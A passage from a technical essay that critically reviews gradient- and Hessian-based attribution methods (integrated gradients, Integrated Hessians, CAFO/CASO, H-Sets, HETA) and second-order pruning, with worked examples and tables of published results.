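The scores add up to the average of F′(t) from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that average equals F(1) − F(0), which is f(x) − f(b). So integrated gradients satisfies completeness no matter how far x is from b, even if the function has isolated kinks along the path. For example, take the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, whereas gradient times input gave 0.

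Two runs of the network are enough to compute the total, f(x) − f(b), so the method's value depends on how it divides that total.

If f is quadratic, the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at its midpoint. For the product, a single gradient at (1, 1.5) therefore gives scores of 3 and 3. The gradient and Hessian-vector product at (2, 3) gave the same scores when we divided the interaction equally. The two approaches differ only when f has terms above second order.

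### Interactions of every order, merged into one score

Suppose f contains the term x₁ᵃx₂ᶜ and the baseline is zero. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to x₁, multiplied by the input's x₁, is a × tᵃ⁺ᶜ⁻¹ times the value of the term at the input. Averaging over t gives x₁ a share a/(a + c) of the term and x₂ a share c/(a + c). Deng and colleagues prove that, in general, each feature gets all of the terms that contain only that feature, plus a share of every interaction term in proportion to the feature's exponent in it. For the product of five features, where the quadratic estimate was −5, each feature gets ⅕.

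Their proof expands f at the baseline, so it needs the Taylor series to converge to f at the input. For the logistic function expanded at zero, the series diverges at distances greater than π. The scores still sum to the difference in f between the input and the baseline there, because the fundamental theorem of calculus doesn't require a series.

But a single score per feature doesn't show how features interact. The function 1.5x₁ + x₂ also gets scores of 3 and 3 at (2, 3), although its features don't interact. Setting x₁ to zero lowers that function by 3 and the product x₁x₂ by 6, but you can't see this difference from the scores.

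### Applying the method to its own output

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, recover the pairs with a method called Integrated Hessians. A feature's score is itself a function of the input, so one can attribute that score to the features in turn. Write φᵢ(y) for feature i's score at a point y:

φᵢ(y) = (yᵢ − bᵢ) × average over s of gᵢ(b + s(y − b))

Now differentiate with respect to another feature, yⱼ. A small change in yⱼ moves the point at fraction s by only s times as much, so the derivative is

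(yᵢ − bᵢ) × average over s of s Hᵢⱼ(b + s(y − b))

To apply integrated gradients again, average this over the points y = b + tD and multiply by Dⱼ. At each of these points yᵢ − bᵢ is tDᵢ, which gives the score for a pair:

Γᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ × average over s and t of st Hᵢⱼ(b + stD)

For a feature with itself, the factor yᵢ − bᵢ also changes, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γᵢᵢ = Dᵢ × average of gᵢ(b + stD) + Dᵢ² × average of st Hᵢᵢ(b + stD)

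(The 2021 paper prints Hᵢⱼ in the last term. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* has the correct version.)

All the entries sum to the drop, f(x) − f(b), which follows from applying completeness twice. Applying it to φᵢ shows that the entries in row i sum to φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(b). The displacement is zero at the baseline, so φᵢ(b) = 0 and the row sums to φᵢ(x), feature i's ordinary score. Applying completeness to f then shows that these scores sum to the drop.

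For the product at (2, 3), the average of st is ¼, and all four entries come out at 1.5:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal entries main effects, meaning what remains of a feature's score after subtracting its interactions. That name is hard to accept here, since neither feature has any effect while the other is at zero. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the pair the whole 6. Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't assign joint effects to single features, but they object that it doesn't connect its interactions to the Shapley values, and they consider the choice subjective.

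Integrated Hessians helps most where the function is flat at the input. The paper's example is a network that computes exclusive-or, so its output is high when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output returns to its baseline value, and integrated gradients assigns zero to both features, just as it does when both are off. The Hessian at the input is also zero, because the network is saturated. Integrated Hessians assigns 5.48 to each feature's interaction with itself and −5.48 to each cross entry, correctly showing that each feature has a positive effect and that their interaction cancels these effects.

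The ReLUs in a network must first be replaced with SoftPlus. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the sum of the path average's two cross entries approaches about 0.35 as the SoftPlus gets sharper, while the Hessian at the input approaches zero. The true interaction is 1, so the path average detects the interaction but underestimates it.

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. With a zero baseline, the cross entries of Integrated Hessians therefore vanish as the SoftPlus approaches a ReLU. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1) has an interaction of 2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −1, but Integrated Hessians would give 0 in this limit.

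### Tests on simulated data

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's *Explaining Explanations* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, tests the methods on two datasets whose true interactions are known. Both use five independent, normally distributed features. In one, the label is the sum of all ten pairwise products, with coefficients ranging in magnitude from 10 down to 1. The other replaces each product with the minimum or maximum of the pair. A network with two hidden layers explained over 99% of the variance in each dataset's labels. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's interactions and the true ones, both for individual inputs and for average magnitudes over the dataset.

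| Method | Products, individual | Products, average | Min/max, individual | Min/max, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 | 1.000 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 | 1.000 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.002 | 0.794 | 0.000 | −0.285 |
| NID | – | 0.855 | – | 0.878 |

(Contextual decomposition tracks each feature group's contribution through the layers. NID works only for whole datasets.)

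The gap between 0.991 and 0.008 is probably not strong evidence for averaging along a path. For a sum of products, the Hessian contains the true coefficients, and multiplying each entry by the two features' values gives the true contribution. With that multiplication, a network that fits the data this well should score close to 1. Without it, we would expect a correlation near zero, because the Hessian entries don't change with the signs of the inputs. The text mentions a version multiplied by the inputs, but the table calls the method only "Hessian".

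No method did well on individual inputs for the minimum and maximum functions. These functions behave like ReLU networks without biases, so if the baseline was at or near zero, vanishing cross entries may partly explain the poor results.

The 2021 paper uses a different test. The label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions among ten features, and the researchers removed an interaction by multiplying it by random noise in the label. They removed interactions in the order each method ranked them and retrained the network five times after every removal. A good ranking should make the error rise quickly. They tested five kinds of interaction: products, minima, maxima, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of a sum. Integrated Hessians beat the Hessian at the input, NID, contextual decomposition and the finite-difference method ArchDetect on all five. It only matched the two Shapley indices, but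 they are much slower to compute. Even approximating the older index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

The interactions also depended on what the network had learned, as they should. Their rank correlation was zero both with interactions from a network with random weights and with interactions from a network trained on shuffled labels.

Outside simulations, the evidence is mostly examples. For "this movie was not bad", the language model DistilBERT correctly predicted a positive review and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network got the review wrong and had mostly negative interactions. Janizek and colleagues also used Integrated Hessians on a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, and found that venetoclax and artemisinin worked less well together than their separate effects suggested. They confirmed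 this with external data, which makes it better evidence than the movie review example, where the interactions only look plausible.

### Beyond pairs

The method can also be applied more than twice. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* treats attribution as an operation that turns one function into another, so repeating it L times gives a score for every list of L features. The scores at each level sum to those at the level below, and the order of the features in a list doesn't affect its score.

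The paper tests this on 500 noisy samples from

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

After fitting a Gaussian process (a smooth statistical model), the researchers recovered the expected pairs and triples, though they show this in plots and give no accuracy score. They also computed the single-feature scores in three ways and got nearly the same answers, which checks the code but not the explanations, because the algebra guarantees that agreement.

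The labels become harder to interpret at higher orders. The function x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) has 27 third-order scores of 1/27 each. Only six of them involve all three features, so 22% of a purely three-way effect is labeled as a three-way interaction.

### The case from axioms

The argument for integrated gradients rests largely on axioms, and different supporters use different ones. *Interpretability*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why the organisation chose the method to measure how strongly features in one layer of a network affect those in the next. It starts from the three axioms in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem, which are completeness, linearity and a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. It adds a fourth, that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores.

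A theorem Friedman published in 2004 shows that only path methods satisfy all four. A path method adds up slopes along a route on which each feature changes in only one direction, or averages the results over several such routes. Many methods still qualify, including Shapley values, which average over all routes that switch one feature at a time.

Only the straight-line path satisfies Apollo Research's fifth requirement for every function. The requirement is that if we rotate the layer's axes so that one points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit, because the activation has no component along the others. Every path except the straight line moves along those other axes at some point, and for some functions this gives them credit.

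This argument is good for hidden layers, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary, but much weaker for inputs such as income and debt, because nobody needs an explanation in terms of a rotated mixture of the two. An awkward consequence, raised in the discussion below the post, is that for a single input the most relevant direction in a layer is always the activation vector itself. Apollo Research therefore combines the scores from many inputs by taking their root mean square, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

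One commenter rejected completeness, arguing that no sensible method can deliver it. The reply was that scores without a bound on their total hardly count as attributions. The examples so far partly support the commenter, since the complete scores for the product are 3 and 3, and neither matches the change in output when one feature is removed.

Deng and colleagues judge attribution methods by how they divide the Taylor terms. Integrated gradients satisfies their 2023 principles for dividing credit, but so do Shapley values and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, so these principles don't favour averaging along a path over those methods. Their 2020 paper used different criteria: low approximation error, correct division of the terms, and a baseline about equally far from every feature's value. Integrated gradients with a black baseline fails the last criterion because black pixels match the baseline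 while bright ones are far from it, which is also why the method can give a black camera no credit.

### The choice of baseline and path

The scores for the product at (2, 3) show how much depends on the route:

| Baseline | Route | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
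| (1, 1) | Straight line | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | Straight line | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Every row satisfies completeness, so we can't use completeness to choose among them. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives to the straight line for images, including paths that adapt to the network, pass through blurred copies of the image, or follow a generative model.

Apollo Research admits that it has no principled way to pick a baseline. With sigmoid activations, a zero baseline in one layer doesn't lead to a zero baseline in the next, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Using the dataset's average as the baseline has a similar problem, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output for the average input.

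A common compromise is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. The scores then account for the difference between the network's output and its average output, which is a sensible comparison but differs from removing the features. Janizek and colleagues tested this on simulated products of features, against averaging over random points and using either of two single baselines. Both averages found the interactions better than either single baseline did, and training examples worked better than random points.

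### Points between the baseline and the input

The midpoint between a photograph and a black image is a dim photograph, which the network may never have seen in training. For the "fireboat" photograph discussed earlier, nearly all of the rise in probability happened below about 20% of the original brightness, so the scores for that probability come almost entirely from gradients at very dark images. The problem is worse for text. Janizek and colleagues use the vector for the padding token (a placeholder that fills out short texts) as the baseline for every word, and the points between it and a word's vector generally don't represent any word.

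This also makes it possible to manipulate the scores. Suppose someone adds a function to the network that is zero at the baseline and for all realistic inputs, but nonzero in between. Realistic predictions and the sum of their scores stay the same, but credit can move from one feature to another. Janizek and colleagues warn that a lender could exploit this general kind of weakness to hide a model's dependence on race or gender. Other researchers had already shown that integrated gradients can be manipulated, and Janizek and colleagues expect the same of their own method.

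### What the steps cost

In practice, one averages over a finite number of points and computes a gradient at each. With ten equally spaced points ending at the input, the product's scores are 3.3 each, so the total is 6.6 instead of 6. Because of completeness, a wrong total shows that the calculation needs more points. For Integrated Hessians, Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were often enough and that 300 nearly always were. Smoother SoftPlus functions need fewer. However, each point requires a whole Hessian, or one Hessian-vector product if only a single feature's interactions matter.

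Integrated gradients can take more or less compute than ablation, depending on how many connections are measured. For one connection between two features, ablation takes clearly less, since it needs only a single extra run. But Apollo Research wanted every connection between two layers. With 1,000 features in each layer, ablation takes a million runs, while integrated gradients with 50 points takes 50,000 forward and backward passes.

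### What the average leaves out about the input itself

For a function of one feature, integrated gradients returns only f(x) − f(b). For sin(πx) at x = 1, with a baseline of zero, this gives x a score of zero, as LIME did. But small changes at x = 1 do affect the output, as the gradient of −π shows. Lowering x by 0.1 raises the output to 0.31. Conversely, x gets a score of 1 for the saturated function at x = 2, although small changes there have no effect.

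The average derivative along a path from a baseline can be the same for two networks that behave quite differently near the input. This matters to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, because a score measured from a baseline income of zero depends mostly on how the model treats people who earn far less than she does.

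## Do second-order explanations of inputs perform better in tests?

Computing a Hessian takes extra computation, so it should at least change the explanation, and preferably improve it. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) made an early direct comparison of first- and second-order explanations in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. They explained a classifier's cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Unlike the class scores of a ReLU network, this loss has a non-zero Hessian.

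### CAFO and CASO

The explanation is the small change h to the image that would raise the loss the most. The first-order version, CAFO (context-aware first order), looks for the h that maximises

g·h − λ₁‖h‖₁ − λ₂‖h‖²

Here g is the gradient of the loss, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h, and ‖h‖² is its squared length. The first penalty favours changes to only a few pixels, and the second keeps the change small. The second-order version, CASO, adds the Hessian term:

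g·h + ½ h'Hh − λ₁‖h‖₁ − λ₂‖h‖²

The heatmap shows the size of each entry in the best h. With λ₁ = 0, setting the derivatives to zero gives

CAFO: h = g / (2λ₂)

CASO: h = (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix. CAFO is therefore just the gradient, rescaled. A positive λ₁ moves every entry of the gradient towards zero by λ₁ and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. Singla and colleagues present this penalty as a way to account for groups of features, but CAFO still scores each pixel from its own derivative alone. Only the Hessian in CASO connects one pixel to another.

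### The Hessian of the loss

Within one linear region, a ReLU network's class scores are z = W'x + c, where W has one column per class, holding the gradient of that class's score. Let p be the list of class probabilities, and let y be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, so the chain rule gives

g = W(p − y)

To get the Hessian, we differentiate again. Only p changes with x, because y is fixed and W is constant within the region. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and with respect to another score zⱼ it is −pᵢpⱼ. As a matrix, this is diag(p) − pp', where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Applying the chain rule once more gives

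H = W(diag(p) − pp')W'

The formula saves memory because it uses only probabilities and first derivatives of the class scores. For a 224-by-224 colour image and 1,000 classes, W takes about 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 90 for H. Singla and colleagues computed the Hessian's eigenvectors (the directions it only stretches) and eigenvalues (how much it stretches them) for ResNet-50 in about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

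### Why the two agree when the network is confident

Suppose the correct class is class 1 and has probability 1 − δ, and each other class i gets a share qᵢ of the remaining δ. Let vᵢ be the gradient of class i's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score. Ignoring terms in δ²,

g = δ Σ qᵢvᵢ

H ≈ δ Σ qᵢvᵢvᵢ'

If all the vᵢ were the same, H would equal gg'/δ. This matrix has rank one and maps any vector perpendicular to the gradient to zero. CASO's solution would then be a multiple of CAFO's, and the two heatmaps would be identical.

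Singla and colleagues prove that H approaches this form as the number of classes, c, grows, if the network is nearly certain and the wrong classes are all equally likely. Under these assumptions, the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − pp' is c times each of the other non-zero eigenvalues. With 1,000 classes, it is about 32 times the square root of the sum of the others' squares.

Real classifiers usually give most of the leftover probability to a few similar classes, such as other breeds of dog. If a single rival gets all of it, H again has rank one. If two rivals share it equally, and the gradients of the three class scores are equally long and at right angles, the second eigenvalue is a third of the first. A network with two classes has a rank-one Hessian parallel to the gradient at any confidence, so the Hessian can have this form without many classes.

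The agreement also has a simpler reason. λ₂ must be greater than L/2, where L is the largest eigenvalue of H, because otherwise CASO's objective can grow without limit. Singla and colleagues use λ₂ = L/2 + 10, so CASO stretches the Hessian's leading direction by a factor of at most 1 + L/20 relative to the others. L shrinks in proportion to δ, so this factor approaches 1 as the network becomes certain, whatever the number of classes.

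Heatmaps can match even when the second-order term isn't negligible. For two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the correct class's score minus the other's. At z = 5, the probability of the correct class is 0.993.

| Fall in z | True rise in loss | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0114 | 0.0067 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.033 | 0.117 |

The Hessian term corrects most of the error in size for the short step, but it doesn't change how the pixels rank. For the long step, the linear and quadratic estimates are both far too small.

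### The test on ImageNet

Singla and colleagues computed first- and second-order explanations for 1,000 random ImageNet images with ResNet-50, setting λ₁ to zero to isolate the Hessian's effect. They scaled the two explanations for each image to the same length and plotted the distance between them against the network's confidence. The explanations were nearly the same when confidence was high and differed considerably when it was low. The pattern was similar in SE-ResNet-50, which contains sigmoids and so isn't piecewise linear.

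The distance shows that the explanations differ, but not which is better. Singla and colleagues conjecture that CASO is more faithful at low confidence because it accounts for curvature. They did not test this, and they compared their heatmaps with those of other methods only by eye. One of their criteria was that a heatmap should highlight the object and not the background, which is different from being faithful.

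*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) later compared CAFO and CASO in a deletion test called ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, fills the gaps by noisy interpolation, and averages the resulting fall in the output for the predicted class. The comparison used four networks and two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs called CUB. CAFO and CASO had the same average score to two decimal places in all eight combinations of network and dataset, but CASO took between 13 and 123 times as long. The test used only images that the networks had classified correctly, so most were probably high-confidence cases. The result therefore supports the finding that the two explanations agree in such cases, but provides little evidence about the conjecture.

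### H-Sets

The method that Mehrotra and colleagues propose, H-Sets, uses the Hessian of a class score to find groups of pixel values that interact:

1. Replace the ReLUs with a smooth substitute.
2. Divide the image into regions with the segmentation model Segment Anything (SAM), and start from the value in a region with the highest integrated-gradients score.
3. Compute that value's row of the Hessian and add the values whose entries exceed 0.5. Repeat from the strongest of these until the group has 2,000 members (3,000 for CUB).
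4. Build groups in other regions in the same way, up to five in total.
5. Draw random subsets of each group, measure the average absolute slope in each subset's direction along the path from baseline to input, and add up the results.

Step 3 ignores negative entries, so it misses redundant features. Step 5 uses only first derivatives and would give a group a positive score even in a linear function, which has no interactions. Because of the absolute value, f and −f get the same scores, so H-Sets can't satisfy the linearity axiom, although the paper claims it does.

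The table shows ROAD scores, where higher is better.

| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients | CAFO and CASO | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
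| CUB, ResNet-101 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet-121 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

H-Sets also beat the two other interaction methods in the main comparison, Archipelago and MoXI, in all eight cases. But DeepLIFT, which appears only in the appendix, beat H-Sets on two ImageNet networks. On CUB, H-Sets beat integrated gradients by only 0.02 to 0.05. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image, while integrated gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

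A second test replaced random groups of features with their baseline values and correlated the groups' scores with the change in output. Mehrotra and colleagues say that H-Sets consistently did best, but in their own results it did worse than Archipelago with DenseNet-121 on both datasets. For every method, nearly all the average correlations were below 0.15, so the test doesn't separate the methods well.

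The component-removal experiments don't show that the Hessian is responsible for the gains. Starting each group from a random value instead of the one with the highest integrated-gradients score lowered the ROAD score in all eight cases, for example from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG16 on CUB. These runs still used the Hessian to choose the rest of each group, but on three of the four CUB networks they scored lower than integrated gradients alone. Removing SAM made little difference on three of the ImageNet networks and lowered the score on three of the CUB networks. Raising the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 had no clear effect.

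None of these experiments removed the Hessian itself. A simple control would fill each group with the values that have the highest integrated-gradients scores in the same region, then score the groups as before.

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to explain why a language model predicted a particular next token. Each earlier token gets the score

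M × (½S + ½K)

- M is the token's share of the attention that flows through the layers to the predicted position, weighted by the size of the vectors being passed along. The paper calls this a causal gate, because a token with no path to that position scores zero.
- S measures the curvature of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to the earlier token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. Hessian-vector products with random vectors provide the estimate.
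- K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the token is masked.

K is a form of ablation, so only S depends on a local approximation. S is also quite different from the quadratic estimate of a drop in output because it has no gradient term. A token that affects the log-probability linearly therefore gets an S of zero, however much it matters. The main formula for S uses only the token's own part of the Hessian, which leaves out interactions between tokens, but a definition in the appendix includes them.

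Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods, including integrated gradients and attention rollout, which uses only attention. They tested four models, GPT-J, Phi-3 Medium, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Their main measure, Soft-NC, is a version of comprehensiveness that perturbs tokens according to their scores instead of deleting them. For GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3, 9.2 and 3.8 on three datasets, while the best competing scores were 2.05, 1.89 and 1.91.

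The paper also uses 2,000 test paragraphs, each combining part of an irrelevant story with a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The test measures the share of the total score on the relevant words minus the share on the story. HETA's scores are never negative, so this difference can't exceed 1. The paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10, which are therefore hard to use.

Most of the component-removal experiments don't isolate the Hessian. With all three parts, the average Soft-NC for GPT-J was 9.78. It was 3.12 with M alone, 2.89 with S alone, 2.23 with K alone, and 4.31 with S and K but not M. What one needs is M and K without S, and another experiment seems to provide this by varying the weights on S and K:

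| Weight on S | Weight on K | Faithfulness error | Agreement between active and passive wording | Overlap with labelled words (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Adding S to K improves all three measures, while S without K does worst. It's unclear whether M was active in these runs, because the formula includes it but another table gives the same agreement and overlap figures for a version labelled "KL Only". The labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the paper sometimes calls them human annotations.

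The most direct test replaced the Hessian H with squared gradients and kept the rest of the method. The score on a deletion test fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and the overlap with the labelled words fell from 0.89 to 0.81, so first derivatives alone recovered most of the performance. This isn't surprising, because for a confident ReLU classifier H is close to gg'/δ, whose diagonal entries are the squared gradients divided by δ. Language models aren't ReLU classifiers, and the remaining gap suggests that their Hessians contain some useful information that squared gradients miss.

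The squared-gradient version took 240 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens, compared with 455 for the full method. Keeping only the 64 strongest directions of the Hessian took 330 seconds and scored 0.59 on the deletion test. These timings seem too low. Masking every token in turn for a model with 6 billion parameters should take at least 5 seconds per input on the A100 chip used for these runs, even at its peak speed and with earlier computations reused. The reported times are less than half a second per input, so the runs presumably masked fewer tokens than the method describes.

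The main results are also inconsistent. The average of the three GPT-J scores above is about 7.8, but the component-removal table gives 9.78 for the same method, supposedly averaged over all datasets.

### How the test can favour a method

Tests with small perturbations favor explanations that are accurate close to the input, while deletion tests favor those that are accurate over the whole distance to the baseline. For example, the function f = min(x₁, 1) + 0.2x₂ has gradient (0, 0.2) at (2, 2), but its average slopes along the straight path from a baseline of zero are (0.5, 0.2).

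| Change to the input | True drop | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from the average slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Set x₁ to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to zero | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The gradient is perfect for the small change, and the average slopes are perfect for both deletions. Adding the Hessian at (2, 2) would not change these results.

A heatmap's shape can also affect its score in deletion tests. If a test removes scattered pixels and fills them in from their neighbours, the image hardly changes, but removing a compact region can take away a whole beak or wheel. Methods that select compact regions, as H-Sets tends to, therefore probably score better on ROAD, whether or not they use a Hessian to find those regions.

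The number of values that H-Sets ranks also has surprisingly little effect. For MobileNetV3 on ImageNet, five groups of 250 values scored 0.42, and five groups of 5,000 scored 0.37. The smaller groups cover only 0.8% of the image. Once the test has removed them, all the remaining values are tied at zero, so much of the ROAD score may come from how the software breaks ties. Scoring random groups of the same size and shape would show how much.

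HETA may have a different advantage, because K measures the effect of masking and the tests also mask or perturb tokens. But K alone scored only 2.23 on Soft-NC, so this can't explain most of HETA's lead.

The finding that CAFO and CASO agree for confident classifiers comes from comparing the explanations directly and is supported by a proof, so it doesn't depend on any of these tests. The conjecture about low confidence remains untested. H-Sets beats integrated gradients on ROAD, but nobody has shown that the Hessian is the reason. The squared-gradient experiment with HETA is better evidence for second derivatives because it compared both versions on the same test, but the paper's figures contain inconsistencies, so the experiment should be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

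## Which approximation works for attributing an output to weights?

A network adds up contributions from its inputs, and a product of weights scales each contribution. In a plain network with ten layers, that product has ten weights, one from each layer on the path from the input to the output. Attributing a deep network's output to its weights therefore has the same problem as attributing a product of five features to those features. The linear estimate of the effect of removing all five features was 5 times the true drop, and the quadratic estimate was −5 times the true drop.

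### Depth multiplies the estimate

Take a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, hold the input fixed, and multiply all the weights by a positive number k. The first layer's outputs grow by the factor k. The second layer receives inputs that are k times as large and multiplies them by weights that are k times as large, so its outputs grow by k², and so on up to the final score:

f(x, kw) = kᴸ f(x, w)

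The score is homogeneous of degree L in the weights, although it is only homogeneous of degree 1 in the inputs. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

g·w = L f

Differentiating twice gives

w'Hw = L(L − 1) f

Here g and H contain derivatives with respect to the weights. Setting every weight to zero makes the output zero, so the true drop is f. The linear estimate of this drop is Lf, and the quadratic estimate is Lf − L(L − 1)f/2, which simplifies to L(3 − L)f/2.

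| Layers | Linear estimate ÷ true drop | Quadratic estimate ÷ true drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −35 |

A network without weights outputs zero, which we know without an approximation, but the approximations also quickly become inaccurate for smaller changes. The next table shows how much the output of a ten-layer network drops, as a percentage of the original output, when all its weights shrink by the same percentage.

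| Reduction in every weight | True drop | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.56% | 10% | 9.55% |
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| 20% | 89% | 200% | 20% |
| 30% | 97% | 300% | −105% |

The quadratic estimate is very accurate at 1% and still clearly better than the linear one at 10%. At 30% the two are about equally wrong, and beyond that the linear estimate is closer.

The factor of L comes from counting the same output once per layer. The output f is homogeneous of degree 1 in the weights of any single layer, so each layer's gradient-times-weight scores add up to f. That total is correct for each layer on its own, because setting all of a layer's weights to zero reduces the output to zero. But summing the scores over every layer of a ten-layer network gives 10f.

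Dividing every score by L makes the scores sum to the output. Integrated gradients gives exactly the same result if the path runs straight from zero weights to w, because the gradient at a fraction t of the way is tᴸ⁻¹ times the gradient at w, and the average of tᴸ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/L. For this kind of network, integrated gradients therefore ranks the weights in the same order as gradient times weight, but it takes many gradient calculations instead of one.

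Most modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged, so routes through the network differ in length. The linear estimate counts a route through two weight matrices twice and a route through ten of them ten times, so dividing the estimate by a single number cannot correct it. Biases, attention and normalisation layers change the formula further.

For a single weight, the linear estimate is much better. Each route from input to output uses at most one weight from each layer, so as long as no ReLU switches, the output is a linear function of any one weight and the estimate is exact. The diagonal of the Hessian is then zero, so a correction that uses only the diagonal would not change the estimate for the class score of such a network. All the second-order terms are interactions between weights in different layers.

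### Why pruning turned to second derivatives

Pruning methods have used both linear and quadratic approximations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) traces gradient-based pruning to Mozer and Smolensky, who used it in 1988 to find units that a network could do without. A year later, LeCun, Denker and Solla's Optimal Brain Damage used second derivatives to estimate the effect of deleting individual weights.

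The reason for going to second order is that pruning usually concerns the average loss over a dataset. Training lowers this loss until it reaches a minimum, or gets close to one, and at a minimum the gradient is zero. The linear estimate then predicts that deleting any weight changes nothing. The first term that can be non-zero is the quadratic one. For a single weight wᵢ, it gives

rise in loss ≈ ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

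The Optimal Brain Damage score ranks weights by their size and by how sharply the loss curves in their direction, so deleting a large weight can barely increase the loss if the loss is flat in that direction.

The gradient of the average loss can be zero even if no example's loss has a zero gradient. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts the label 1 with probability σ(w), where σ is the logistic function. If 80% of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, the average loss is lowest at σ(w) = 0.8, where w ≈ 1.386. At that point, the derivative of the loss is −0.2 for each example labelled 1 and 0.8 for each example labelled 0, so the average derivative is zero. The second derivative is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for every example.

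| Examples | True rise in loss if w = 0 | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled 1 (80%) | 0.470 | 0.277 | 0.431 |
| Labelled 0 (20%) | −0.916 | −1.109 | −0.955 |
| Average | 0.193 | 0 | 0.154 |

The linear estimate is useless for the average, but for every individual example it has the right sign and is roughly the right size. An attribution explains one output for one input, so the rows for individual examples are the relevant ones. A class score also has no minimum to worry about. In the bias-free network above, g·w = L f, so the gradient can't vanish unless the output is zero. The usual argument for second-order pruning, that the gradient vanishes at a minimum, therefore doesn't justify second-order attribution.

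First derivatives can also rank weights for pruning if one squares each example's linear estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. In the example, the squared estimates average 0.8 × 0.277² + 0.2 × 1.109² = 0.307. Half of this is 0.154, the same as the Optimal Brain Damage score. The two match because, for the loss −log p, the average Hessian equals the average of gg' if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. Real networks satisfy this condition only approximately, so the two rankings can differ, but the equality explains why squared gradients are a reasonable substitute for curvature.

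Optimal Brain Damage ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork introduced a few years later, includes them and also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted one. Minimising the quadratic approximation under the condition that wᵢ becomes zero gives

rise in loss ≈ wᵢ² / (2 [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

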